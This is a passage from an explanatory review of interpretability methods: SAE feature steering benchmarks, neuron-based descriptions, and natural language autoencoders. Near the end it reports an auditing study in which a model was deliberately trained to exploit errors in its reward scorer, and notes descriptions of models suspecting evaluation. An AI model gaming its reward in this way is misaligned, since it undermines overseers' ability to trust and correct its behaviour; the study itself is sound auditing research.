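| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 718 | 11 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 1,211 | 3 |
| Pointer-like, all three types | 239 | 3 | 3 | 233 | 0 |

These counts cover only features selected for particular tasks, so they don't show what share of a whole dictionary represents concepts or functions. The result for pointer-like features is also partly due to the task design, because the correct answer changes from prompt to prompt. The result for value-like features is more surprising, because the researchers selected these features for their role in changing a single kind of fact, yet only 25 of 10,632 (about 0.2%) had one consistent effect.

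A feature without a consistent effect can still matter a great deal. Hoang and colleagues removed nine pointer-like features together, whose effects no fixed list of promoted words could describe. Accuracy on one task fell from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 94% on average.

### AxBench and the replies

If a feature's effect varies so much, one would expect steering by label to work poorly. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench*, a benchmark that compares ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

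$$S = \frac{3}{1/r_{\text{fluency}} + 1/r_{\text{instruction}} + 1/r_{\text{concept}}}.$$

A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. On average, asking the model to include the concept scored about 0.9. LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, scored about 0.6, and SAE features chosen by their Neuronpedia labels scored below 0.2.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. They distinguished features that mainly respond to patterns in the input from features that have a recognisable effect on the output, and found that few do both well. Each feature's *output score* measures how much turning it up makes the model produce the tokens the feature is supposed to promote. Leaving out features with low output scores improved steering two- to threefold and made SAEs competitive with methods trained on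 labelled examples.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels as well. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature in two layers of Gemma 2 9B, they looked for the tag that best matched the posts on which the feature was often active. Their matching score combines specificity and sensitivity but weights specificity much more heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. They dropped rare tags and features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas AxBench used one strength for all.

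With these changes, SAE features scored close to LoRA for several forums but still below prompting. A comparison with 100 random features and their Neuronpedia labels gave low scores, much as in AxBench.

The new labels are based on activations rather than effects, and dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. This suggests that activation-based labels can predict effects fairly well if they are tested against a large set of labelled texts, and that careless labelling causes part of the apparent gap between activation and effect. Better labels aren't the whole explanation, because the selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels.

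AxBench and the replies are therefore compatible. AxBench measured what happens when a user trusts existing labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected up to 50 features per forum from a dictionary of about 131,000. Their result shows that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, but not how a typical feature behaves. The same method did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well.

### Predicting side effects

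Testing every feature by steering takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know in advance which ones will have consistent effects and few side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict this for 300 features in each of four models. *Stability* measures how closely a feature's effects in different contexts follow a common line. *Collateral spread* is the number of features in a later layer that steering disturbs, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

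The predictions use only information available before steering, such as how often a feature fires, which other features fire with it and how close its direction is to others. In all four models, they were more accurate than predictions from frequency or activation strength alone. The best single predictor varied by model. In GPT-2 it was how crowded the area around the feature's direction is with similar directions, which had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the number of disturbed features. In Llama it was the size of the feature's direct effect on the logits (0.46).

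Duan then used the predictions to pick "clean" and "messy" groups of 25 to 32 features and steered with them on new texts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral spread, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.61 / 0.54* | 3.49 / 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 / 0.80* | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.43 / 0.45* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.28* |

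The method helps users avoid some bad choices, but most of the gains are small. In Gemma and Llama, even the supposedly clean features had a stability of only about 0.2, which fits Hoang and colleagues' finding that consistent effects are rare. Duan also found that the benefit in Llama shifted from collateral spread to stability when the dictionary was four times as large, so a user would have to refit the predictions for each dictionary.

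When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Llama with several features at once, damage appeared whether they turned the features up or down, and the text became much more repetitive. They had expected damage only when they turned the features up, and they had expected the text to keep its normal variety.

### What steering can establish about a label

A successful steering demonstration shows that adding a direction at a certain strength is enough to bring a concept into the output on the tested prompts. Jørgensen and Hansen give the example of an "alcohol" feature. When asked for the French for "good evening", the steered model correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The direction clearly has something to do with alcohol, but the feature could be active on health warnings about drinking and inactive on wine lists. Steering can't reveal this because it adds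 the direction everywhere.

Removing the feature is a better test of what it normally does. If removing it while the model processes a text that naturally activates it makes the model less likely to continue with the concept, the model was using the feature at its ordinary strength. This result holds only for texts like the ones tested. The feature may have a second role in other texts, as the three Qwen features appear to have in recipes.

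A demonstration can fail for many reasons besides a wrong label. The steering strength may be unsuitable, other features may supply the same content, or the feature may mainly affect where attention goes. The scoring method can also produce a failure. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a "China" feature and asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended the Forbidden City in Beijing. The judge gave the answer full marks for the concept but an overall score of zero because it ignored the question. With a "cavalry" feature, the model turned a chicken that was ready to eat into a horse, and the judge gave the answer zero for the concept as well.

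An activation-based label describes the text on which a feature is active, so only a test of its specificity or sensitivity can refute it. Failed steering is evidence only that turning the feature up or down does not have the effect the label suggests. For example, turning up the "gender bias awareness" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet increased measured gender bias.

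## Neurons and written descriptions as alternatives to a learned dictionary

Absorption, missing features and differences between training runs come from the sparse autoencoder, not from the model it describes. In 2026, several groups tried to do without the autoencoder. Some went back to the model's own neurons, and one replaced the list of features with a written description of each activation.

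### Strong and weak neuron activations

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. They work at Goodfire, an American startup that develops interpretability tools. The model is a *mixture of experts*, in which each MLP layer contains many small MLPs and only a few of them process any one token. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, after passing one of them through a smooth relative of the ReLU:

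$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector that the layer reads from the residual stream, and $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ are the neuron's two weight vectors. The product $a$ can be strongly positive or strongly negative. These two extremes are the neuron's *poles*, and they can respond to different inputs.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers to zero each time the model ran raised its loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, which together make up 6% of its activations.

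The result means an analyst can ignore most neurons at any moment, but it doesn't show that the remaining activations are interpretable. A small rise in average loss can also hide larger damage to difficult tasks, since many tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict.

### Finding a neuron's roles

Researchers usually interpret a neuron by asking what its top-activating texts have in common. Tigges and colleagues treat this question as secondary. For a given firing, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used the output. They then group firings with similar connections into *modes*, each of which is one role the neuron plays in the model.

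One example is a neuron with a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Someone who read only the texts that activate it most might never see one about tornadoes, or might dismiss it as noise. This method treats the tornado firings as a separate mode if, for instance, neurons for storms drive them and neurons for place names drive the rest. It would count the two topics as one role if the same neurons drove both and the same later neurons used the output.

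Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The others had a small number of modes, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. A mode includes a neuron's effects as well as its causes, so it avoids some of the problems with labels based on activations. But the number of modes a neuron has must depend partly on how similar two sets of connections have to be to count as the same mode.

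### What the descriptions can predict

AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

- **Detection.** A language model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the comparison was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token. At strong activations, these predictions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
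- **Writing.** Texts based on the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison because almost no random passage is about Colorado, so even a vague description such as "the American West" would score well. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. Omitting the rare passages about tornadoes from the description would also barely lower its score, just as the label "references to coffee" lost little by omitting coffins.

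The 95% also doesn't determine how reliable the predictions would be on ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the model is wrong on 5% of those 100 and 5% of the rest. It would find 95 of the 100 but wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its positive predictions would be right. If all its errors were misses instead, every positive prediction would be right.

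The simulation test is more demanding because the predictions have to be right about individual tokens and are judged by their effect on the model. But like the specificity test on the Golden Gate Bridge feature, it focuses on strong activations, where descriptions fit best. Goodfire has a better reason than most for this choice, because it showed that weak activations have little effect. Even so, a reader can't tell from the description why a neuron is weakly active on a particular text.

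The writing test shows that a description includes something that activates the neuron, but not that it includes everything that does. A paragraph packed with Colorado place names could break the activation record without revealing that the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

Goodfire designed both the agents and the tests, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. However, the model's weights are public and the company has published an atlas of the neurons, so other researchers can check the descriptions.

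### Was superposition the wrong explanation?

The study followed an October 2026 essay by one of its co-authors, Cammarata. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons. Cammarata himself had co-authored the 2020 paper that introduced this explanation for image models.

Cammarata's main example is the neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it responds to a pointed V shape they share. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases show that the explanation does more than redescribe the original examples, because nobody would predict a pool table from "cats and cars". HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge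 Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their shared feature.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the new version. When he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than neurons that each responded to several unrelated things. This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not cause such mixing in InceptionV1. The result may not carry over to language models, which have to store far more rare concepts than an image classifier does.

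For most of the remaining cases, Cammarata proposes *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron develops new meanings from its original one during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron in a language model seemed to respond to a mix of the letters "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata, quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, explained that the decoded addresses contained "pr" words.

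The description "words with 'pr', in any encoding" predicts new cases. But only someone who knows the other neuron's history could get from "iy" to "do it yourself", so a reader would still need to list both meanings to predict when it fires. Recursive generalization may explain why the two meanings share a neuron, but it doesn't make the neuron highly specific to either.

### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's most quoted figure is that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI had counted only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpretable. As thezvi points out, the two figures aren't measurements of the same thing:

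| Model | What counted as interpretable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | A short explanation captures over half of the variance in the neuron's activation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, sample of 500 neurons, 2026 | The neuron has one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One pole of the neuron has one main job | about 90% |

The criterion in the first row comes from the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. It is much stricter than the others, because an explanation can identify a neuron's main meaning and still predict its activation poorly. The increase from 1.7% to 70% within one model therefore reflects both better tools and a looser standard, and the published figures don't separate the two effects.

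Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and says the result depends on how much one counts weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its firings seemed unrelated but came just before the word "boat". His tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

Some OpenAI employees called the essay a historic moment, while Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said it was "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Nanda thinks that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that readable neurons would give a complete picture. Hindustan Times reports an example in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a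 plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. A dictionary that describes features one at a time can also miss what they represent in combination.

Readable neurons wouldn't rule out superposition in the residual stream. Far more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions, so if each neuron has its own meaning and writes in its own direction, the stream must still hold more concepts than dimensions. Cammarata's evidence is therefore strongest against superposition in neurons. Most public dictionaries describe the residual stream, where the original argument for using a dictionary still applies.

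He describes a neuron for the sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative, and says that neurons for such feelings and social cues are among the most common he has found. This neuron would be a clear case of a context-bound emotion, and no sparsity penalty on a dictionary could have created it. There could still be another neuron for righteousness in general.

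### Comparisons with dictionary features

In March 2026, the conference EACL published a comparison that at first sight favours dictionaries. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how differently a unit behaves on texts about different concepts. For each of $k$ concepts, they estimated the distribution $P_i$ of the unit's activation and calculated

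$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(P_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

Here $M$ is the average of the $k$ distributions and $H$ is entropy in bits. Suppose a feature is either on or off, and is on in 90% of sports articles and 10% of business articles. The average is an even split, with an entropy of 1, and each topic's distribution has an entropy of about 0.47. The score is √(1 − 0.47), or about 0.73. It would be 0 if the feature behaved identically on both topics, and 1 if the two distributions didn't overlap.

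The table gives average scores for Gemma 2 2B and two of its public dictionaries:

| Texts grouped by | Model's own units | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topic | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotion | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia category | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Type of named entity | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

Dictionary features separated the concepts better in every row, but with the larger dictionary, the gain for emotions was less than half of any other gain.

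These results don't contradict Goodfire's, because Fereidouni and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single number in the hidden state that passes between layers, not a hidden unit of an MLP. There was little reason to expect those numbers to correspond to concepts.

The scoring also favours sparse features. Any unit that activates only on texts from one concept scores 1, so a feature that fires on a single text in the collection counts as perfectly separated. Components of the hidden state are almost never exactly zero, so they hardly benefit from this rule. Features in the larger dictionary fire on average about a fifth as often as those in the smaller one, which may partly explain the larger dictionary's higher scores. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) notes that such scores also depend on external concept labels. For example, a feature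 for sadness at funerals would look well separated on texts labelled only by emotion.

Fereidouni and colleagues provide stronger evidence by trying to remove one concept while leaving the others intact. Their new method weakens each activation according to the probability that it came from the target concept. With this method, dictionary features gave more selective removal than the model's own units in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they instead set the most active units to zero, dictionary features did better in only 19 of 40. This is consistent with features responding to several concepts at different strengths, so that deleting a whole feature also damages the other concepts it responds to.

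The evidence for MLP neurons is more favourable. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), their neuron circuits for subject-verb agreement were about as small and as faithful to the model's behaviour as circuits of SAE features.

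*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares neurons with the features of a *transcoder*, a network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output through sparse features. Many of these features each tracked a single neuron. The strongest neuron activations accounted for most of the layer's computation and were about as interpretable as the transcoder's features. The transcoder's other features varied between training runs, but they represented many readable concepts that had no dedicated neuron, so someone who browsed only neurons would miss them.

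### A text in place of a list

Neurons and features both divide a model's activity into units that each need a label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, instead trained a language model to write a few short paragraphs about a single activation vector. Their *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two models. The *verbalizer* receives the vector in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises

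$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\mathbf{h}-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the original vector, $z$ is the verbalizer's description of it and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. This is the reconstruction error of an SAE with a text in the place of the feature strengths.

Both models start as copies of the model under study, and training proceeds as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would probably attend to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
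2. The verbalizer then writes descriptions of new activations, and the reconstructor rebuilds each vector.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors. Ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same errors.

The descriptions explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after the first step, and between 60% and 80% by the end. The reconstruction error does not measure whether the text is readable. In some early runs without the first step, the descriptions became gibberish while the reconstruction still improved.

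A sentence can express relations that a list of features leaves out, such as whether the actor saw the chef or the chef saw the actor, and which modifier goes with which noun. If a widow is relieved after a funeral and her son is sad, the list "widow, son, relief, sadness, funeral" would fit a sad widow and a relieved son equally well. A sentence links each emotion to the right person without needing a separate entry for every combination.

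Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker writing in English. Separate features for "English", "Russian" and "user" wouldn't express this. The researchers later found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

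Editing a description can also change what the model does. In one test, researchers asked the model for an odd number but told it that even numbers earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token and computed the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. Adding this difference to the model's activation made the model give odd numbers more often. In another test, replacing a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse" worked only about half the time.

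### How informative the descriptions are

The researchers evaluated the descriptions on five kinds of task where they knew what the activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the score for Opus 4.6's descriptions rose from 83% to 86%. These tests compare stages of training rather than different methods, and a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all of them.

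Descriptions also mentioned user traits that could be inferred from the context, such as gender or occupation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give these as examples, without an accuracy figure for either in the text. A correct description wouldn't show whether the information came from the activation or the verbalizer. If a user mentions working as a nurse, the activation might contain only the occupation, and the verbalizer might add "she" because it has learned the same association between nursing and women as the model. Conversations with male nurses would help to distinguish the two sources.

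Researchers compared NLAs with SAEs more directly in an auditing task. An AI agent had to discover why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. The cause was that the researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed errors in the system that scored its answers. Agents with an NLA could find this cause without access to the training data, while an SAE didn't reliably help. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

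This is a real advantage, but the verbalizer started as a copy of the odd model, so its weights already contained the relevant knowledge. The result also depended on the layer, since NLAs for a later layer mentioned specific habits but not their common cause.

### How a description can be wrong

A verbalizer can write fluent but false claims. One description of a text about Korean historical records got the theme right but falsely claimed that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, in general, claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly the same throughout training.

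Two patterns may help readers judge a claim in a written description. True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to settle individual cases. The evidence for both patterns comes from claims about the input text, which readers can compare with the text itself, but they can't check a claim that a model suspects a test or plans a rhyme in this way.

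The researchers checked claims of that kind by varying the situation. Descriptions were more likely to say the model was being evaluated when it actually was than in ordinary use, and less likely to say so when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. This supports using the descriptions to compare situations, but it doesn't show how likely any one description is to be right.

An SAE feature can also have a wrong label, but its activation is a fixed calculation that anyone can repeat on new texts. One can do something similar with an NLA by choosing a word such as "sad" and counting how often it appears in descriptions of sad texts and other texts. This is slow because each description takes around 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

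They also acknowledge that the descriptions don't show the geometry of a model's representations. The phrase "a sad child" could come from separate directions for sadness and children, or from a single direction for sad children.
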